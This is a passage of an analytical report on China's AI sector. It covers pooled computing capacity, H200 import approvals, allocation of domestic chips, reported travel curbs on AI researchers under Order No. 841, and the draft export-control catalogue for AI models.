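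Some of the capacity is idle. Computing facilities had a utilisation rate of 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to China Economic Net's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). That average covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025) found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* that use varied widely between sites, and it singled out centres built by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to become more useful. The academy is a research institute under MIIT, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

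### Why pooled data centres are not a training cluster

To train a large model, a developer divides the work among thousands of chips. Each chip processes some of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and start the next step together. Very fast cables carry this traffic within a building, but the links between cities are much slower.

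For a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds to send it. If the chips need 20 seconds to calculate each step and then wait for the exchange, they are idle for 160 of every 180 seconds. A training run that would take two months in one building would take a year and a half. A link four times as fast would cut the exchange to 40 seconds, but the chips would still be idle two thirds of the time.

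Low latency does not solve this, because training depends much more on how much data the link can carry than on how quickly a signal arrives. China Daily reports that signals take at most 5 milliseconds to travel between Inner Mongolia and Beijing. This is useful for a chatbot, which sends short messages and needs a quick reply.

The developer can also exchange updates less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before the sites combine their results. In the example above, they would calculate for 10,000 seconds and exchange data for 160, so the chips would be idle less than 2 percent of the time. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this method in *DiLoCo* (2023) and matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but their models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the American startup Prime Intellect used a version of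 it to train a larger model on machines on three continents, but that model had 10 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as the one in the example.

Google has trained much larger models across several data centres, starting with the first Gemini Ultra in 2023. But it used its own chips and fast network, and it controlled every site. This is good evidence that a wealthy company can join a few large, nearly identical sites, but little evidence about whether dozens of small sites with different owners can be joined.

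Another problem for small sites is that each needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, including the extra numbers that track past updates, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes. According to the academy's report, centres with a capacity on the order of 100 PFLOPS (a tenth of an EFLOPS) are suitable for smaller models and for inference (running a finished model for users). Such a centre has the speed of about 100 H200s, which together have only 14 terabytes of memory. The academy says pretraining, the long first stage in which a large model learns from raw data, requires a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips. Global Times reports that China had 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025.

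The pool also contains many kinds of chips. Chi and Xu (2026) report in a state newspaper article, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, that FlagOS, software from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 companies. FlagOS makes it easier to move a finished model from one chip to another. Training a single model on several kinds of chips at once is harder. If two groups of chips get equal shares of the work and one is half as fast, the faster group waits half the time. Developers can give the slower group less work, and MERICS reports that Alibaba has found a way to train one model on foreign and Chinese chips together. However, Alibaba knows exactly what hardware it has and can tune its software for it.

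The network is therefore most useful for inference, fine-tuning and small models. MIIT is experimenting with computing "supermarkets" and "banks" that would make it easier for small companies to rent capacity. A frontier developer could also serve its users from the network and keep its best chips for training. The network might help several developers survive, but it won't give any of them a frontier cluster.

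### Who may buy Nvidia chips

Until 2025, American rules largely determined which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could buy. MERICS reports that in 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million H20s, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. In December it approved sales of the much faster H200 to selected Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, but the Chinese government held up the purchases.

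A Chinese company now needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By May 2026 the United States had licensed about ten firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has to approve each purchase, and for months it approved almost none.

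In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips, according to a report by The Information cited in the Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the combined total might stay below 200,000. Citing the same report, 권 (2026) adds in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* that companies could use the chips only for training and had to run inference on Chinese ones. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

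Few chips arrived immediately after permission was given. A week later, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the permitted chips off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run that many.

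A delivery of ten thousand H200s can make a real difference to a developer. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed for three months, the chips could do about nine times the computation of the final training run for V3, DeepSeek's 2024 model. Newer models need much more computation than V3, and developers also use many chips for experiments. Still, a rival without such a delivery would have to rent computing power, wait, or accept slower Chinese hardware.

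Sales picked up after August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, four times the deliveries reported in August. Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November. The sales figure comes from Nvidia's earnings call and is much more reliable than the reports about who received what.

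The named buyers are all large or famous. No report of the July approvals or the August deliveries names Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun or Z.ai. This looks like favouritism, but there are other possible explanations. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, so the US government would probably have blocked sales to it anyway. Smaller startups also tend to rent chips from cloud companies, so an H200 that Alibaba buys may be used to train a customer's model.

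Even so, case-by-case approval lets the NDRC choose winners without announcing a policy. It could, for example, approve 10,000 chips for one developer and tell another that its application needs more detail. Reported approvals have so far gone to at least four competing developers, which fits a preference for a few strong firms much better than a plan to back only one.

### Who gets Chinese chips

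The state has also reserved part of the market for Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had banned foreign AI chips from new data centres with any state funding. Projects less than 30 percent complete reportedly had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The government has not published this rule. The 80 percent requirement in the NDRC's draft plan would continue the same policy but leave a little room for foreign technology.

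A ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres hurts startups that rely on subsidised city centres, because they have to adapt their software to Chinese chips, while ByteDance can keep using Nvidia chips in centres it paid for itself. The ban does not favour one private developer over another if they all train outside state-funded centres.

Officials have also pressed developers to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to do so for its next model. According to its unnamed sources, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. MERICS also found the same year that DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C inadequate for training, and described frequent crashes and immature software. If the Financial Times is right, the pressure delayed the country's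 best-known developer, which would be hard to square with DeepSeek being a chosen champion. Officials may have cared more about Huawei's chips than about DeepSeek's schedule.

Chinese chips are still scarce. Huawei and its competitors depend on the same advanced production lines at SMIC, where Huawei already has the largest share. Triolo expects SMIC to expand these lines, with the government working alongside SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to allocate the output, as Graylin and colleagues report from Shanghai. Officials therefore help decide which chip designers get production capacity, which affects how many chips each can sell to model developers.

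Huawei, which also trains its own Pangu models, decides who gets its chips first. Its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend chips into one system. Triolo expects its first users to be Huawei's Pangu team, state-backed clouds, telecom operators, other state enterprises and laboratories that need fully Chinese equipment. Independent frontier developers with reliable access to Nvidia chips would come later, partly by choice. This is the clearest case of the state sector getting better access to computing than private developers, although most private developers would prefer other hardware.

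AI developers that cannot get Nvidia chips may have to buy from Huawei, which competes with them through its Pangu models. Huawei could sell its newest systems to these rivals late or at a high price, but it has a strong reason not to, because every leading developer that adapts its models to Huawei's Ascend chips makes the chips more attractive to other customers. Huawei also earns far more from hardware than Pangu is likely to bring in.

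### Where developers train their models

In July 2026, the people Graylin met in Shanghai said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. They also said Chinese developers still did most frontier training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners outside China. Triolo heard that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. These accounts come from unnamed people, and companies seldom disclose where they train their models. But the accounts make commercial sense, since Nvidia's software is mature and researchers' time is expensive.

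Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which weakens Beijing's control over it. The NDRC's approvals cover chips that enter China, and a Chinese network operator cannot allocate the capacity of a data centre in Malaysia. A startup that is on no official list can still train a large model if it can pay for offshore computing power. The startup still depends on Washington, which could tighten its rules on foreign cloud services, and possibly on MOFCOM, if China restricts exports of the technology for building large clusters.

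The largest private companies also have their own clusters in China, which use Nvidia chips bought before the restrictions and, increasingly, Chinese chips. The table shows what is known about the hardware behind recent models.

| Developer | Model | Reported training hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | 50,000 Chinese AI chips | Chi and Xu |
| China Telecom | Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips | Chi and Xu |
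| ByteDance | Seed-OSS series | Chinese chips for pretraining | Chi and Xu |
| Z.ai | One version of GLM-5.2 | Huawei Ascend chips | Graylin and colleagues |
| Moonshot | Kimi series | Nvidia Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia (alleged) | Graylin and colleagues |

LongCat-2.0 is the most important of these. Gul also reports that Meituan trained it without any Nvidia hardware, and that it reached the top three on the OpenRouter marketplace by the end of June 2026. That rank shows that many developers chose the model, perhaps partly because of a low price. Still, a food-delivery company has trained a popular large model entirely on Chinese chips, so MERICS's 2025 judgement that Huawei's chips were especially unsuitable for large training runs no longer holds for Chinese chips in general.

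China Telecom's model is smaller, with 285 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion at a time. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adapted the model's design and the training software to the Ascend chips, which raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent. In late November the company livestreamed the training system for three days. The broadcast was partly advertising, but it also suggests that the company expected training to run without frequent crashes.

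MiniMax's M4 model is a weaker example than its publicity suggests. Huawei helped make M4 run on Ascend chips, and Chi and Xu describe the companies' joint work on inference but do not report that MiniMax trained the model on those chips. At the launch in December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100 and blamed the shortage of computing power. MiniMax had redesigned the model so that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters some of its calculations, and Yan said it had become 55 times as efficient in two months.

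Inference is moving to Chinese chips faster than training. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. One chip earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, according to Chi and Xu. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move in a similar order, starting with inference and fine-tuning and moving their main pretraining runs only once Huawei's new system has proved reliable.

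This shift has mixed effects on the number of lineages. With more usable Chinese chips, a developer can survive without Nvidia. But each company needs engineers to adapt its models to these chips, and a giant like ByteDance can spare them more easily than StepFun. As developers leave offshore data centres, they will also depend more on suppliers that Chinese officials can influence.

### Could the state force a merger or build its own frontier model?

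The state probably has, or could soon get, enough computing power to train a model near the frontier. Six of Huawei's largest new systems would contain 49,152 chips, almost as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. Electricity is not an obstacle either. China Mobile has contracted for AI data centres with more than 7 gigawatts of capacity, and 2 percent of that could power 70,000 chips if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

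China Telecom has shown that a state company can complete a large training run on Chinese chips. Its 8,192-chip cluster is about a sixth the size of Meituan's, and Xing4.1-Preview has not yet been shown to compete with the best Chinese models. A bigger cluster would help, but the state sector would still have too few researchers with recent frontier experience.

Forcing private developers to merge by withholding computing power would be harder. If officials wanted Moonshot to join DeepSeek, the NDRC could refuse Moonshot's chip imports, Huawei could delay its orders, and the state telecom companies could decline to rent it machines. Moonshot could still use Alibaba's cloud, since Alibaba is a shareholder, or train its models abroad. Officials would have to block those options too, probably through private instructions to several companies. Moonshot might then fall behind within a year and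 accept a merger. ByteDance and Alibaba could hold out much longer because they already own computing clusters.

There is no report that officials have tried this. The NDRC has let several rivals buy H200s, and the state is paying for more Chinese capacity that many developers could use. The shortage of chips has made it harder to stay near the frontier. American export controls and the limits of Chinese factories explain much of the shortage, and Beijing's import approvals have made it worse.

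Beijing's leverage would grow quickly if Washington stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Startups would then have to get computing power inside China, from Huawei, the state telecom operators or larger companies that compete with them. The NDRC could decide which startups could keep competing by choosing where to send the next batch of chips.

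## Travel limits on AI researchers

Chinese officials have made it harder for some experienced AI researchers to leave the country. Press reports often conflate three separate measures: officials advised AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held employees' passports, and government agencies later told selected people to get approval before any trip abroad.

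### From advice to official approval

At the end of February 2025, about five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but had not banned such trips. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials feared that researchers would reveal technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, or that the US government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The last fear had a precedent, since Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in 2018. The Journal also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, though this may not have been because of travel restrictions,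 since he rarely appears in public.

In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. Later articles give other dates. A May 2026 article in The Next Web gives two dates for the start of the controls at DeepSeek, first "earlier this year" and then March, shortly after R1, which must mean March 2025. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026) gives December 2025 and credits Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's May 2026 article doesn't give that date or mention High-Flyer. March 2025 is the best-supported date for the first report, although High-Flyer may have collected the passports earlier.

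By 26 May 2026, government agencies had begun to require selected founders, researchers and executives to get permission before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. The article names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the firms affected. Some engineers at private firms already had to tell the authorities about foreign trips, but usually did not need permission. The Next Web's account of the Bloomberg report describes engineers handing their passports to their employers, but Bloomberg mentions this practice only at state-owned enterprises.

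On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now covered some families. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site relaying the report, says the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about this, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua. Internetua dates the original curbs to the beginning of 2026, while Newtalk says only "earlier this year". The difference may come from translation, so Internetua's date is weak evidence for a January start.

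| First report | Measure | People affected | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | The Wall Street Journal |
| March 2025 | Employer holds passports | Some DeepSeek staff | The Information |
| 26 May 2026 | Official approval before foreign trips | Selected people at private AI firms | Bloomberg |
| 28 September 2026 | Official approval for relatives' trips | Families of some AI and chip executives | Bloomberg, relayed by Newtalk |

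Neither Beijing nor the companies have publicly confirmed or denied the reported approval requirement. The industry ministry (MIIT), DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in May. The evidence for all four measures in the table therefore comes from unnamed sources. Three news organisations found different parts of the story over 19 months, which makes it very likely that officials are limiting travel. The details of the approval system are less certain because they come almost entirely from Bloomberg.

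### Exit bans and Order No. 841

Border officers enforce exit bans under published rules. The basic statute is the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). Article 12(5) lets departments of the State Council stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the departure may endanger national security or interests. This ground is broad because it depends on what might happen after the person leaves rather than on a past offence.

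The State Council added a technology-specific ground for exit bans in Order No. 841, published on 31 July 2026 and in force from 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets MOFCOM and other departments bar citizens from leaving if those citizens have violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It also allows bans of six months to three years for illegal border crossings and crimes abroad, but sets no time limit for the technology ban.

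The authority that imposes a ban must normally give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. It can skip this notice if telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could first learn of the ban at the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, conclude in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that the order creates no general system of exit approval and that officials may not bar people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. But the lawyers also show how easily a researcher might commit a violation, advising companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversations could transfer controlled technology across the border.

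A researcher at a conference in Singapore might explain an unpublished training method over dinner. If the method is on the list of controlled technologies, the conversation may count as an unlicensed export, and MOFCOM could bar the researcher from the next trip. Adding AI technologies to the export catalogue therefore also expands the grounds for exit bans.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses this "wide remit" only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The best-known case in AI predates Order No. 841. The Financial Times reported that the authorities barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving China while investigating the company's sale to Meta. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, says the order now gives such bans a clear legal basis.

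However, the order cannot be the basis of the approval system Bloomberg described, because that system was already running in May and reportedly covers people because they are important, whether or not they have violated anything. Officials could have relied on Article 12(5), secrecy law, or private instructions without a formal decision.

### Secrecy rules and the practice at state employers

China's state secrets law requires people in posts with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. After leaving such a post, they face restrictions on travel and employment for a period. Work on a commercial chatbot would not ordinarily involve state secrets. The Next Web reports that the justification for collecting employees' passports was their possible access to state or commercial secrets. Access to a company's commercial secrets does not by itself bring employees under the state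 secrets law.

State employers have controlled travel for much longer. State-owned enterprises commonly hold the passports of senior executives and Party officials, and Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers for years. *China Limits Public Employees’ Travel, Clamps Down on Students Abroad* (Wong, 2025) describes a further tightening for public-sector workers in August 2025, so the limits on private AI staff followed a wider trend.

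Song and Guan distinguish these workplace rules from exit bans. Traveling without the employer's permission is generally an internal disciplinary matter for a public official. Border officers are required to stop the official only if a competent authority has formally imposed an exit ban and notified them. An official who has the employer's permission can still be banned from leaving by another authority.

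Whether a formal travel ban exists may make little practical difference to a DeepSeek engineer. An engineer without a passport cannot fly abroad either way. China's passport law forbids illegally retaining another person's passport, but an employee who wants to keep a good job is unlikely to sue over it. An engineer who has a passport but lacks approval might legally be free to leave, but the officials who gave the instruction could still make trouble for the engineer's company afterwards, much as with other informal guidance.

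The legal basis for controlling relatives is weaker still. A spouse who has never worked in AI has no technical secrets to reveal. Song and Guan note that even for public officials, Order No. 841 does not automatically restrict relatives who apply for foreign residence or nationality on their own. Officials may include families because a founder whose spouse and children remain in China is more likely to return from a business trip.

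### Moving a team through a foreign investment

A founder could also take a team abroad by opening a company in Singapore and transferring staff there. The State Council's outbound investment rules, Order No. 837, took effect on 1 July 2026 and address this route by restricting investors from sending technical staff abroad in connection with exports that China prohibits. Because the restriction applies to the investor, it can affect a relocation even if none of the employees is on a travel list.

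Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe Order No. 837 as the first systematic regulation of outbound investment at this level of government. Earlier rules came mainly from individual ministries and dealt with companies. 兰, 王 and 解 (2026) explain that the new rules also cover resident individuals as investors, control what crosses the border along with the money, and create a security review for investments abroad. A founder who personally pays for a Singapore office would therefore need to consider them.

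These rules still allow ordinary expansion. MiniMax, for example, can open a sales office abroad without sending anyone who knows how to train its models. The restriction matters more when a startup wants to move its research team abroad along with its technology. Song and Guan recognise this and single out core-team relocations and foreign takeovers for legal review.

### Who needs permission and who grants it

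Bloomberg's sources said that the authorities add people to the list after assessing each person's importance to the country. Seniority and employer matter less. A young researcher who designed a crucial part of a model could be on the list while the company's head of finance is not. The assessment seems to involve no application or hearing, and officials inform the person afterward. Newtalk relays that Beijing plans to add more people over time.

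Bloomberg reports that "relevant authorities" grant approval but does not name them. It asked MIIT for comment, which might mean the ministry is involved, but a reporter would probably ask MIIT about any restriction on the AI industry. A local office might handle the paperwork while a security agency makes the decision. Bloomberg also does not say how many people need approval or which positions officials might add. The Next Web mentions "several thousand researchers" but gives no source, and the number may be a guess at the size of the field.

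The most important missing information is how often officials refuse requests. If they approve nearly every trip within a few days, the system mainly tracks who is travelling and reminds them to be careful. If they refuse half the requests, or often answer after the conference has ended, it comes close to a travel ban. Newtalk stresses that the measures do not bar everyone on the list, or their families, from leaving. This rules out a blanket ban but does not show how often people get permission.

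It is also unclear whether the approval requirement covers trips to Hong Kong. Under the exit-entry law, travel from the mainland to Hong Kong counts as an exit, although Hong Kong is part of China. If the requirement uses the same definition, the founders of MiniMax and Z.ai may need permission to meet investors in Hong Kong, where their companies' shares trade.

The reported requirement and the technology ban in Order No. 841 both apply to Chinese citizens. The order does not exempt those who work for foreign companies, and the Japanese news agency Kyodo counts them among the order's targets, according to the Thai site RYT9. Foreign researchers at Chinese laboratories face different rules. CISTEC notes that the exit-entry law lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if another law, which could include export-control law, provides for it. Order No.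 841 also allows entry bans of one to five years on foreigners who lie in a visa application.

Some returning researchers fall between the two groups because they became American or Canadian citizens while abroad. China does not recognise dual nationality, and Song and Guan explain that Chinese citizens who settle abroad and voluntarily acquire another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one. The rules for Chinese citizens should therefore not apply to them. But if they still use old Chinese identity papers, they may face penalties and trouble at the border, and the authorities can now compare records more easily.

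### Leaks, poaching and returning researchers

Travel limits can protect knowledge that a company has not written down. Companies seldom publish which experiments failed or how engineers kept a long training run stable. A foreign laboratory could learn much of this by hiring a few experienced people, and the travel approval system makes such hiring harder. Officials can refuse suspicious trips, and researchers who must explain each trip may avoid meeting foreign recruiters.

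The travel limits only partly protect against leaks. Researchers can still talk to foreigners online, and Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods themselves. Foreign experts can also travel to China, and Graylin met the heads of Chinese laboratories in Shanghai two months after Bloomberg's first report. The limits would be more effective at keeping researchers from moving abroad permanently than at preventing leaks.

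Nor would they stop the poaching that hurt DeepSeek most visibly, since its Chinese rivals can hire its researchers without anyone crossing a border.

Fewer researchers might have left for the United States even without the new controls. The Next Web reports that migration of AI specialists to the United States dropped 89 percent after 2017. That figure is not limited to Chinese researchers, and most of the period had passed before officials gave the first known travel advice. American visa policy and better jobs in China could explain part of the decline.

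The approval system may also encourage some people to leave sooner, a possibility both of Bloomberg's reports raise. Officials select researchers once they have become important, so an ambitious graduate who fears being listed has a reason to take a foreign job early. China would then keep its established experts but lose some of the people who might have replaced them.

Chinese researchers in California face a similar choice about whether to return to China. A job at DeepSeek or Moonshot may pay well, but accepting it could mean needing permission to travel abroad to visit friends, attend conferences or see children at school. Because the limits extend to families, a spouse's career may suffer too. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than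 sticks" for keeping talented people.

Travel limits can help a laboratory keep its staff, but they can also deter recruits, and the second effect can be larger. Suppose that without limits a laboratory would lose six senior researchers to foreign employers over two years and hire eight from abroad, a net gain of two. If limits prevented five of the departures but deterred six of the recruits, it would lose one researcher and hire two, a net gain of one. No published data show how large either effect is in China. The country also depends less on researchers returning from abroad than it once did, because its own universities train many new ones.

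Missing conferences harms joint research more than it harms companies that can read papers online, because collaborations often begin with people meeting and learning to trust each other. The Next Web notes that international collaboration has been a strength of Chinese academic AI research. If officials approve trips late or refuse them without explanation, foreign partners may stop inviting the people on the list.

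### Effects on the number of lineages

Travel limits probably help keep existing lineages in China, because a founder who cannot move to Singapore with the research team has to continue at home, sell to a Chinese buyer or stop. However, no leading developer among the twelve is known to have been close to moving its whole training programme abroad, so the limits have probably kept few lineages from leaving so far.

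The travel limits may also make it easier to start new AI companies. As reported, they do not prevent a listed researcher from leaving Alibaba to join StepFun or found a company in Hangzhou. If that researcher would otherwise have gone to an American laboratory, a Chinese developer gains an experienced researcher. Xiaomi entered from outside the field and built a popular model family with the help of researchers hired from competitors.

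The limits probably burden startups more than large companies, because a startup's founder often has to persuade customers and investors in person, while Alibaba has many executives who could make the trip. MiniMax would be particularly exposed because it earns most of its revenue abroad. A developer that rents chips in Southeast Asia can run them from China, though its engineers may sometimes need to visit the data centre. Small companies could lose some business because of the delays, but this would not necessarily drive any of them out of the field.

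Officials could also use travel permission to favour particular companies. They might let one founder attend investor meetings in Hong Kong and keep a competitor waiting until the funding round is over. There is no report of this happening. The two companies Bloomberg names, Alibaba and DeepSeek, compete with each other, and the reported purpose of the limits is to protect technology.

The reports describe limits on foreign travel only. Restrictions on changing jobs inside China would have a much larger effect. If the authorities classified frontier research as secret and strictly applied the post-employment rules for people with access to state secrets, a DeepSeek researcher might have to wait months or years before joining a rival. New companies would struggle to hire experienced researchers, and existing developers would gain a strong advantage.

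### Strategic assets or ordinary security practice

According to Bloomberg, the Chinese state now sees elite AI engineers as "strategic assets". The selection method supports this reading. People are reportedly listed for their importance to the country, which may last as long as their talent, whereas an ordinary secrecy system would restrict them based on the information they had received and release them once it became obsolete. The inclusion of founders and families also fits an effort to keep people in China, since spouses seldom have technical secrets to protect.

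Officials may instead have extended an old security practice to the private firms where the sensitive work now takes place. When nuclear scientists and senior engineers worked mainly for state institutions, their employers could control their travel. Most of China's leading language-model researchers work for private companies, so the same concern about leaks would lead officials to those companies even if they had not changed their view of the value of talent. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the September rules "send a message" that China will act against leaks in sensitive fields. Bloomberg's sources called preventing leaks a key policy goal and said the approval system was not necessarily connected to Manus.

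The second reading, ordinary security practice, explains the tools well, since officials have used passport custody and travel approval for years. It does not explain why they would choose people by national importance or include their children, which the first reading explains better. But the evidence on both points comes from a few anonymous accounts, and the published order requires an actual violation. If the approval requirement ended when a researcher left sensitive work, the case for ordinary security practice would be considerably stronger.

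Under either reading, the state has a reason to keep capable researchers in the country, and it can do so while they work for competing companies. Travel limits are therefore poor evidence that Beijing wants a single developer. To create one, officials would need to control where researchers work inside China, and neither Order No. 841 nor the reported approval system does that.

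## Controls on sending models and technology abroad

A breach of China's technology-export catalogue can lead to a researcher being barred from leaving the country, but the catalogue matters more to companies that sell or publish models abroad. Announcement No. 48, the draft revision of October 2026, would extend the catalogue to the most capable AI models. The draft covers the transfer of a model itself, including the publication of its weights (parameters).

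### The technology-export catalogue

The catalogue has two parts, as CSET explains in its translation of the July 2025 edition. Companies may not export technologies in the first part under any circumstances, and they need a licence to export the restricted technologies in the second, much longer part. Technology not listed in either part can be exported freely, unless it has both civilian and military uses and falls under separate export-control lists. In the 2023 edition published by MOFCOM, the first ground for a ban is national security, along with the public interest and public morality.

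China's regulations on technology trade set out the licence procedure. A company applies to MOFCOM, which consults MOST and has 30 working days to decide. The company may negotiate the substance of a deal with the foreign customer only after approval in principle. MOFCOM then has another 15 working days to check the signed contract. The two reviews can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations.

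### From private meetings to a public draft

In June 2026, Chinese officials began private talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. MOFCOM led the talks, which also involved the NDRC and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. At that point, outsiders had only press reports and one unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars, so the strictest option may never have had much official support.

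Press reports differed on what officials wanted. Reuters reported on 7 July that the limits might cover both open-weight and closed models, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Officials were also considering restricting funding for AI startups and making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Two weeks later, two people involved in the talks told the Financial Times that MOFCOM had discussed limits on sending training data abroad and on letting foreigners download model weights. Foreign customers would keep access to the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. MOFCOM also wanted to stop Western companies from buying star startups, as Meta had tried to buy Manus.

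That summer, Chinese companies were giving away models that officials could plausibly consider dangerous in the wrong hands. RANE notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, and that in June the US government had blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, described Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against security risk and controllability. Open release makes the models more competitive but makes security and control harder, since nobody can recall a published model.

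Announcement No. 48 was much milder than the July reports had suggested, since companies can still publish weights. MOFCOM's spokesperson presented the revision as routine and said it was not aimed at any country. In the full interview, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the spokesperson also said the ministries had listened to major companies beforehand. This partly confirms the anonymous reports of the meetings, although the spokesperson didn't name the companies.

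Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer based on the ministry's documents, found no amended draft or final catalogue as of 28 October, and none seems to have appeared since. The ministries took almost a year to finalise their December 2022 draft and more than six months to finalise the January 2025 one. At a similar pace, the AI entries would take effect between spring and autumn 2027.

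Until then, the interim duty to register applies, even to exports already under way. MOFCOM's announcement requires a company to register when it sells a technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control together with its technology. MOFCOM can add cases by notice. This procedure is separate from the CAC's filing system for services offered in China.

### Which AI technologies are on the draft list

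Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 proposed additions would be in the prohibited part and 26 in the restricted part. Those totals include medicine and solar power. The table shows the most important of the 23 AI entries. The numerical thresholds come from the draft's first annex, which Token Runner quotes item by item. The entry on "important data" comes from a state-media account's summary, given in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

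| Technology | Threshold | Proposed status |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Any size | Prohibited |
| Agents built mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | High performance | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | None reported | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Any size | Restricted |
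| Other large models | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Advanced agents | 20 steps per task, 60 agents at once, 200 tools | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | None reported | Restricted |
| AI chip design and advanced packaging | 14 nanometres or smaller | Restricted |
| Large computing clusters | More than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

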